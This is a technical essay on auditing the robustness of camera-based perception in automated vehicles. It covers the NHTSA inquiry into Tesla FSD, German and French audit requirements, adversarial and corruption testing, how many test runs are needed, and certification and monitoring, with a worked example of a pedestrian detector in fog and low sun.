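- the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in the data for training and testing two versions of the warning software;
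- how often each version warned correctly, warned needlessly or failed to warn, and the threshold at which it warned;
- the reasons for a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

A request for test results does not show whether the tests took place. Much of the material is not public. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla sought confidential treatment for all of one earlier response, so no public version exists. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (March 2026), Tesla also asked for confidential treatment of marked material about eight incidents. Companies often protect technical data in this way, and nobody can infer from these requests what Tesla tested or how the system performed.

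Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline for some of them and kept the original date for the rest, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). This stage of an inquiry, called an engineering analysis, usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article openly critical of Tesla. That would put the end around September 2027. NHTSA must complete this stage before it can seek a recall, as Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports, citing Reuters, but the agency can also close the case without one.

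## How an auditor can check that the right perturbations were tested

NHTSA knew what to ask Tesla because cars had already crashed in glare, fog and dust. An auditor who examines a perception system before it goes on sale has no crashes to work from, so they have to find the missing tests another way. Public bodies in Germany and France have tried to specify what such an audit should require. They give sensible advice on how to test but leave the choice of perturbations largely to the developer.

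### The German requirements

The German work comes from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), not the British standards body with the same initials. Its *Automated driving as an AI application area* lists conditions a driving system must cope with, such as changing light, reflections, partly hidden signs and dirty sensors, but does not specify how strong they are.

In BSI's first case study, *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested two networks on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), about 52,000 photographs of signs in 43 classes. They chose perturbations to suit road conditions, including rotation, noise, blur and changes in brightness. An image counted as robust only if they found no change within the stated range that made the network get it wrong, so an error at a single angle was enough to fail an image in the rotation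 test.

Both networks scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, rotation, brightness and hue. Under ℓ∞ pixel changes, the smaller network was robust on only about half the images and the larger one on almost none, even though the larger one was more accurate on clean images. Brightness scores also dropped sharply when some parts of an image could become brighter while others became darker, as happens with reflections. A supplier could therefore pass or fail a brightness test depending on which brightness changes the test included.

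The study also gives a good reason to test combinations. Robustness was 94.7% for shifting the image, 93.0% for rescaling it and 85.5% for both together, so 14.5% of images failed the combined test. If that test included each change on its own, at most 5.3% + 7.0% = 12.3% of images failed under a single change. At least another 2.2% failed only when both changes were applied, and separate tests would have missed them.

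In a project described in its *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), BSI then drew up 50 audit requirements with ZF, a car-parts supplier, and TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, tried three of them on a ResNet-18 trained on GTSRB. For each requirement, the auditor chooses the parameters and justifies them, describes the test, and gives a verdict of pass or fail.

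Requirement 7 is the one that concerns perturbations: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." Someone still has to define "performance", "worst case" and "allowed error". In the trial, Alagarswamy and colleagues required more than 90% accuracy in heavy rain. They added synthetic rain to 2,580 images, and the network failed, with about 79% accuracy. It also failed when PGD was the worst case, scoring about 21% at a budget of 0.3.

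The trial shows that the procedure can produce a verdict, but also how much the verdict depends on the chosen parameters. The rain had no rate in millimetres per hour, and Alagarswamy and colleagues say that experts would have to judge whether it was representative. The PGD budget is nearly ten times 8/255 and is the one Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST's black-and-white digits. On a photograph, it lets an attacker erase brightness differences of up to 0.6. An undefended network that keeps 21% accuracy against this attack suggests that the attack was weak, or that the budget applied to rescaled pixel values. The network still failed, but a pass would have been little evidence of robustness.

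Requirement 30 calls for independent training, test and evaluation data. Alagarswamy and colleagues add that images from one recording should not appear in more than one of these sets. Their network met the requirement because the three sets did not overlap and followed the same distribution. An auditor checking perturbations needs more than this, because test images from the same distribution as the training images will mostly show the same weather.

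Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, rated how ready different aspects of AI were for auditing. Documentation and risk management received good ratings, while security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work. They acknowledge that they based the ratings largely on intuition.

BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) went to the UN working party on automated vehicles in January 2025. usd's *A5* (2026) reports that BSI opened a draft audit framework for AI systems to public comment in July 2026. The framework is meant for providers and operators of AI in general, so it is unlikely to specify how thick the fog in a driving test should be.

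### The French recommendations

PRISSMA was a French research project that ran from 2021 to 2024 and covered automated shuttles and other vehicles that need no driver. Its final report on testing, *Tests and Audit Requirements* by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, describes how to cover enough scenarios without their number exploding as "an open research problem". The operating conditions for the report's shuttle illustrate the difficulty, because they include "all weather", with light and intense rain as examples, but give no rainfall rates.

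For robustness, they propose four groups of tests: changes of lighting, place and weather; adversarial perturbations; common corruptions; and inputs unlike anything in the training data. They also want to test whether the model's confidence falls as its accuracy does. If a detector's confidence in fog averages 90% but it is right only 60% of the time, its calibration error there is 30 percentage points. A car could slow down when its detector reports low confidence, but not when the detector is wrong and still reports high confidence.

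Régnier and colleagues also give advice on border analysis, which helps an auditor find gaps between tested conditions. A tester varies a scenario's settings on a grid, marks each point as a pass or failure, and then concentrates on the border, the points that have both passing and failing neighbours. They warn that a coarse grid can miss failures between its points, while a fine one takes too much computation. In an example they describe, almost a third of all scenarios lay on the border. This is less surprising given that a point on a grid with $k$ settings has up to $3^k - 1$ neighbours, or 728 for six settings.

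Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs instead of comparing each output with a label. For example, a tester can add fog to a recording and check that the steering stays about the same. This requires no labels, but a detector that misses a pedestrian both with and without fog still passes.

Régnier and colleagues are rightly sceptical of neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. The measure comes from ordinary software testing, where programs have separate branches for handling errors, which neural networks lack. The same neurons may be active whether a network is right or wrong. A supplier who reports 95% neuron coverage has therefore not shown that the tests included the right perturbations.

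They note that a weak attack may give an upper bound too loose to be useful, and recommend combining attacks under different norms, but they name ℓ0 and ℓ∞ in one sentence and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in the next. Neither pair covers fog, glare or rotation, so the developer has to decide which perturbations to test beyond bounded pixel changes.

### A nine-step procedure

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey, finds that safety assurance in the car industry does not generally account for data, so the procedure below starts with the dataset. Published results support much of the procedure, but most support only a single step, and many come from image classifiers rather than driving systems. The combination and order of the steps are a matter of judgement.

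| Step | Published evidence | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write each claim as dataset, family, strength and metric | Robustness scores change with all four | How finely to divide a family |
| 2. List the required families and mark the gaps | Robustness carries over unevenly between families | Which hazards belong on the list |
| 3. Repeat the measurement on data from the system's own sensors | A defence can help on one dataset and do harm on another | How much data is enough |
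| 4. Attack band by band | Vulnerable frequencies differ between datasets and models | Where to divide the bands, and what to do with the result |
| 5. Test on held-out families | Some methods lose most of their gain on unfamiliar corruptions | Which families to hold out |
| 6. Check that attacks were adaptive and strong enough | Stronger attacks have lowered most published scores | When to stop looking for a better attack |
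| 7. Tie strengths to physical units | Optics gives formulas for fog and sensor noise | How far beyond the ODD to test |
| 8. Confirm at system level | Errors on recordings predict driving failures only partly | Which cases to drive |
| 9. Retest after changes | Exposure and pixel values alone can alter robustness | Which changes are large enough to matter |

### A detector for fog and low sun

In this invented example, a supplier sells a camera-based pedestrian detector for a car that will drive at up to 60 km/h, in fog with a visibility of at least 100 m and in low sun. The supplier tested the detector on a public collection of street scenes and reports that it found 96% of pedestrians in unaltered images. The supplier also reports two other results, and the auditor begins by rewriting these in the four-part form.

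| Dataset | Family | Strength | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public street scenes | Any change to each colour value | Up to 8/255 | 61% of pedestrians found under PGD |
| Public street scenes | The 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C | Severities 1 to 5, no physical units | 82% of pedestrians found on average |

A detector can find more pedestrians by accepting less certain detections, but the car will then also brake more often for things that aren't pedestrians, such as shadows. The auditor should therefore ask for the rate of false detections and check that every test used the same confidence threshold that the car will use.

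The average can also hide a severe failure in one condition. Fifteen corruptions at five severities make 75 conditions, so if the detector found no pedestrians in the thickest fog, instead of 82% of them, the average would fall by only about one percentage point. The supplier has presumably measured all 75 values, so it could give them to the auditor without running more tests.

The auditor next lists the families of perturbation that the tests must cover. The ODD requires fog that thickens with distance, low sun, and both at once. A hazard analysis would add conditions such as dark clothing and a dirty windscreen, which makes glare much worse. The supplier's set includes a fog corruption, but the fog doesn't thicken with distance. The set also includes a brightness corruption, but brightening a whole image is a poor substitute for sun shining into the lens, which washes out only parts of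 the picture. For attacks, the supplier has tested small pixel changes but nothing an attacker could put on a road sign or a jacket.

### The car's own camera

Even the perturbation families that the supplier tested need to be tested again on recordings from the car's own camera. Yin and colleagues' high-pass filter had opposite effects on two datasets, and Ding and colleagues changed adversarial accuracy by altering only the images' exposure. Results from a public dataset recorded with another camera in another country could therefore overstate or understate the system's robustness.

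The auditor also has to decide where in the camera's processing to add a synthetic perturbation. Real fog changes the light before it reaches the sensor, and the camera then adjusts its exposure and contrast. If a tester adds fog to the finished image, the camera cannot adjust to it. The fog formula also applies to amounts of light, and the pixel values in most image files are not proportional to those amounts. Where possible, the auditor should compare synthetic fog with recordings of real fog from the same camera.

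The auditor can then use the recordings for attacks limited to one frequency band at a time, such as DCT-PGD, reapplying the mask at the end so that the perturbation does not leak into other bands. If the detector is weak at low frequencies, the auditor has reason to give more of the testing budget to fog and shadows, and if it is weak at high frequencies, to noise and compression. These results only help set priorities, because a good result in one band does not show that the detector can handle real conditions in that band. Yin and colleagues found that training on noise with the same spectrum as fog made a model worse on actual fog.

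Detectors are harder to check than classifiers because the same object appears at many sizes. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is 170 pixels high at 10 m and 34 pixels high at 50 m. A pattern that repeats every 34 pixels completes five cycles over the height of the near pedestrian but only one over that of the far pedestrian. The auditor should therefore report the results of band-limited attacks separately for near and far pedestrians.

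### Families the supplier has not seen

The auditor can't easily interpret the supplier's 82% without knowing how the supplier trained the detector. If the training images included added random noise and blur, good results on the benchmark's noise and blur are weak evidence of how the detector handles other conditions. In Mintun and colleagues' tests, one such method kept only an eighth of its gain when tested on new corruptions. The auditor should ask for a full list of augmentations, including any that the supplier used to choose between versions of the model, because that choice also tunes the model to those augmentations.

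The auditor picks held-out families from this list. Mintun and colleagues' measure of the distance between augmentations and corruptions can help to find unfamiliar ones, although it worked poorly for brightness. The held-out families should still be relevant to the car. Drifting smoke, or spray from a lorry in front of a low sun, is both new to the detector and likely to occur, whereas an elastic warp may only be new. Fog is in the ODD, so the supplier ought to train for it. If a supplier who has never trained on fog asks the auditor to treat it as a held-out family, the auditor should hold out something else instead.

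### Whether the attack was any good

PGD gives an upper bound, so the most that the supplier's 61% can establish is that an attacker at 8/255 leaves no more than 61% of pedestrians detected. How close this is to the truth depends on the attack. Several checks are cheap:

- Raise the budget. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no detector can do better than guessing. If the score is still well above that, the attack is broken.
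- Add steps and random starting points until the score stops falling. Mosbach and colleagues exposed the weakness of logit pairing this way, using larger steps as well.
- Run an attack that doesn't use gradients. It should normally do worse than PGD. If it does better, the gradients are probably misleading PGD.
- Copy over perturbations made against a similar model. They should not do more damage than perturbations made against the detector itself.

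An attack can pass these checks without being adaptive. To make it adaptive, the tester needs to know what the defence does and attack all of it, including any filter or compression step in front of the network. For example, if the supplier's detector adds random noise to its input, the attack has to average over many draws of the noise.

The goal of the attack also matters. A detector's training loss usually combines errors in the position and size of boxes with errors in classifying their contents. PGD may raise this loss a lot by shifting boxes slightly, while every pedestrian still counts as found. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker would lower the score of every box that overlaps that pedestrian until all of them fall below the threshold. This attack could reduce the supplier's 61% considerably with the same budget and number of steps. AutoAttack was designed for classifiers, so it needs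 the same kind of changes.

### Metres of fog and degrees of sun

The ODD determines the distance at which to test the detector, because the car has to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the car covers about 8 m in a reaction time of half a second. Braking at 4 m/s² on a damp road takes another 35 m. The detector therefore has to find the pedestrian at 43 m or more. At 43 m, fog with a visibility of 100 m leaves $0.05^{0.43}$, or about 28%, of the contrast. The auditor can define a failure as a run in which the detector has not steadily recognised the pedestrian by 43 m. This is more useful than the share of pedestrians found, which counts a detection at 5 m the same as one at 43 m.

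The supplier's fog results cannot be converted into these terms because no single visibility describes the whole image. For example, one severity level might leave 22% of the contrast everywhere in the image. In real fog, an object keeps 22% of its contrast when the visibility is about twice its distance from the camera. That severity level therefore corresponds to a visibility of about 20 m for a pedestrian 10 m away and about 100 m for one 50 m away.

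The natural way to measure low sun is by its height above the horizon and its angle from the camera's axis, both in degrees. No formula for its effect is as simple as the one for fog, because flare depends on the lens, the windscreen and the dirt on it. The auditor will probably need real recordings, for example of the same stretch of road driven towards the sun when it is at different heights from 2 to 20 degrees. Some recordings should include fog or mist, because droplets scatter a lot of light forwards, which makes the veil of scattered light brightest in the direction of the sun.

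Tests should continue a little past the limits of the ODD, perhaps down to a visibility of 70 m. A detector that works at 100 m and fails completely at 95 m leaves the car almost no time to detect that it should slow down or hand over control.

### How many runs are enough

If each run fails with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

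$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An auditor who sees no failures in 300 independent runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If some runs fail, the auditor needs more runs to establish the same bound.

| Failures seen | Runs needed to bound the rate at 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The auditor has to fix the number of runs and the number of failures allowed before testing starts. If a supplier keeps adding runs after each failure until the numbers look acceptable, the result does not support 95% confidence. It also makes sense to allow for bad luck, because a rule that permits no failures in 300 runs would reject a good detector with a true failure rate of 0.1% about 26% of the time.

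The bound applies only to the conditions the runs were drawn from. Suppose the supplier records 300 runs in fog, but only 30 of them in the thickest fog, where visibility is between 100 and 150 m. If no run fails, the bound on the failure rate is 1% for all the fog runs together but 9.5% for the thickest fog. The fog runs give no bound for low sun. An auditor also cannot conclude from them that an attacker would fail, because the formula assumes that runs are drawn at random, whereas an attacker chooses the inputs.

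A requirement that covers many families needs more runs in each. If each of 20 families has its own 95% bound, at least one bound may well be wrong. To be 95% confident of all 20 at once, the auditor can require 99.75% confidence for each, which takes about 600 runs per family without a failure.

Independence is where most large numbers fall apart. Five minutes of video at 30 images a second contain 9,000 frames, but they show one road, one patch of fog and perhaps one pedestrian. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for any two frames from the same recording, and every recording has $m$ frames, $n$ frames are worth roughly

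$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For a single recording with a correlation of only 0.01, the 9,000 frames are worth about 99. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two. The safe course is to count each recording as one run and to vary the place, the day and the pedestrian between recordings. Adding synthetic fog to the same ten scenes 30 times does not give 300 independent runs either.

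Even 1% is a modest result for a car, because it allows one missed pedestrian in every hundred encounters. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 in the same way would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. No auditor will drive that many for every family, so most runs have to be simulated, and the auditor must then check how well the simulation matches the real camera.

### On the road and after an update

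The auditor next takes some of the cases to a simulator in which the car reacts, and a few to a test track. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi and colleagues perturbed both the camera and the LiDAR data of a real car. Some LiDAR perturbations left over 90% of detections intact but still made the car fail. So besides the cases that hurt the detector most, the auditor should add some at random, including ones that looked harmless on recordings, and repeat each of them several times.

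Test tracks also have a weakness, because testers use standard dummies in place of pedestrians. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could tune a system to recognise the dummies even if it fails to recognise people in varied clothing. This is a concern for the detector in fog, because at 28% contrast, detection may depend on whether a pedestrian's coat is dark or light.

Test results stop being valid when something they depend on changes. According to the summary at GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's World Forum recommended in June 2024 that updates to AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. It is unclear what "significantly" means for a neural network. After retraining, a detector can miss different pedestrians even if its average score is unchanged, so the auditor should compare the old and new versions image by image.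 The sensor tests need repeating when the camera, lens or windscreen changes, or when the system is used in a new region, where the roads, clothing and weather may differ.

### What is left of the supplier's claim

Before any new test, the auditor can already say how much of the original claim stands.

| The supplier's evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| 61% found under PGD at 8/255 | At most 61% against that budget, on the public scenes |
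| 82% average over 15 corruptions | A rough comparison with other detectors tested in the same way |
| Separate results for noise, blur and compression | Some evidence for these families, if the supplier did not train on them and the car's camera gives similar results |
| Result for synthetic fog | Some tolerance for lost contrast, with no visibility attached |
| Result for brightness | Almost nothing about low sun |

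The supplier's numbers can still be accurate, but they don't cover the two conditions for which the customer wants the detector. After the audit, a claim that covered one of them might read: "In 300 separate approaches in fog, with visibility from 100 to 150 m and recorded by this camera, the detector recognised every pedestrian by 43 m." That result would support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, for this fog and this camera. Low sun and fog with low sun would each need a separate claim.

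### Incomplete lists, tuned systems and closed models

No list of families can be complete, because there will always be conditions that nobody wrote down, such as a person in dark clothing in the shadow of a bridge. Held-out families help a little. Experience suggests that a detector that copes with several unfamiliar conditions is more likely to cope with another, but this is not a guarantee. In Dai and colleagues' tests, every defence did very badly against at least one of 180 attacks, even the defences with good averages. It is more honest to limit the claim to the families on the list and to say which others the auditor considered and left out.

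A supplier who knows the tests in advance may tune its system to them. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, publishes its procedures, so manufacturers can plan for the results. Tuning is not necessarily bad when the test is as broad as the requirement. If a test covers fog with visibility from 100 to 1,000 m on many roads, a supplier who tunes a detector to it has built a detector that works in fog. Tuning is a problem when the test is much narrower than the requirement. An auditor can avoid this by announcing the family of perturbations and its range but keeping the test recordings secret.

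However, a hidden test becomes less reliable the more often a supplier uses it. Suppose a supplier submits 20 equally good versions of a detector to the same hidden test, which measures each with a standard error of two percentage points. The highest-scoring version will look about 3.7 points better than it is, purely by chance. The auditor should limit the number of attempts and replace the recordings after a few rounds, although replacing them is expensive if they have to be made in real fog.

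Auditors also often have no access to the model itself. They can still run every corruption test using only the detector's outputs, and they can attack the detector by sending it many slightly altered images and watching how the outputs change. Any failure they find this way is real, but a pass is weaker evidence, because an attacker with the model's weights might succeed where they did not. An attacker who has bought the car and taken it apart may have more access than the auditor. The supplier can make the test stronger by running the auditor's attack code on its own computers while the auditor watches, or by giving the auditor access to the model in a secure room. If the supplier refuses both, the auditor should record the adversarial claim as unverified rather than accept the supplier's own figure.

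### Certification and monitoring

Formal certification avoids the weaknesses of attacks by proving that no perturbation in a given family can change the answer. Randomised smoothing, one of the methods Régnier and colleagues list, works roughly as follows for classifiers.

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each.
2. Classify all the copies and take the most common answer.
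3. Estimate a lower limit $p$ on the probability of that answer. If $p$ is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 norm below $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the majority, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58. The guarantee covers every attack within that radius, including ones not yet invented, apart from a small chance that sampling error made it wrong. But changing every value of a 224×224 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 12.2, about 21 times $R$, and fog changes the image far more than that. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so the car would have to classify hundreds of noisy copies of every image as it drives.

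Fog may suit a different kind of proof because it has so few settings. Suppose the detector's score for a pedestrian is at least 2 above the threshold at every visibility tested, at intervals of 20 m. If an engineer can prove that the score never changes by more than 0.1 per metre of visibility, it can fall by at most 1 between tests, because every visibility in between is within 10 m of a tested one. The score therefore stays above the threshold. Proving such a limit is hard for a large network, and the result would hold only for one scene and for the fog formula, which only approximates real fog.

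Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues warned in 2021 that certification could give a false sense of security, because the methods of the time mostly covered pixel changes and did not scale to the networks used in practice. Any certificate still covers only one family of perturbations, so the auditor has to ask about the others.

Monitoring in use can find conditions that nobody listed. UN rules for driver-assistance systems, in force since September 2024, have a section on monitoring their operation (UNECE, 2024). A car can also monitor itself by checking whether the camera image looks unlike the training data or whether the detector's confidence has dropped. It could then slow down in fog thicker than the ODD permits.

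Such a monitor needs an audit too. Suppose fog beyond the limit occurs in one of every thousand minutes of driving. If the monitor detects it 95% of the time and raises a false alarm in 1% of minutes without such fog, fewer than one in ten alarms would be real. Lowering the false alarm rate usually means missing more fog.

Records from the road are also incomplete, because a detector that misses a pedestrian doesn't record the miss. To find misses, the operator has to compare the camera with another sensor or pay people to check a random sample of recordings. An operator who finds an unlisted condition can add it to the list and repeat the audit for it, but the operator's cars will already have been driving in that condition.
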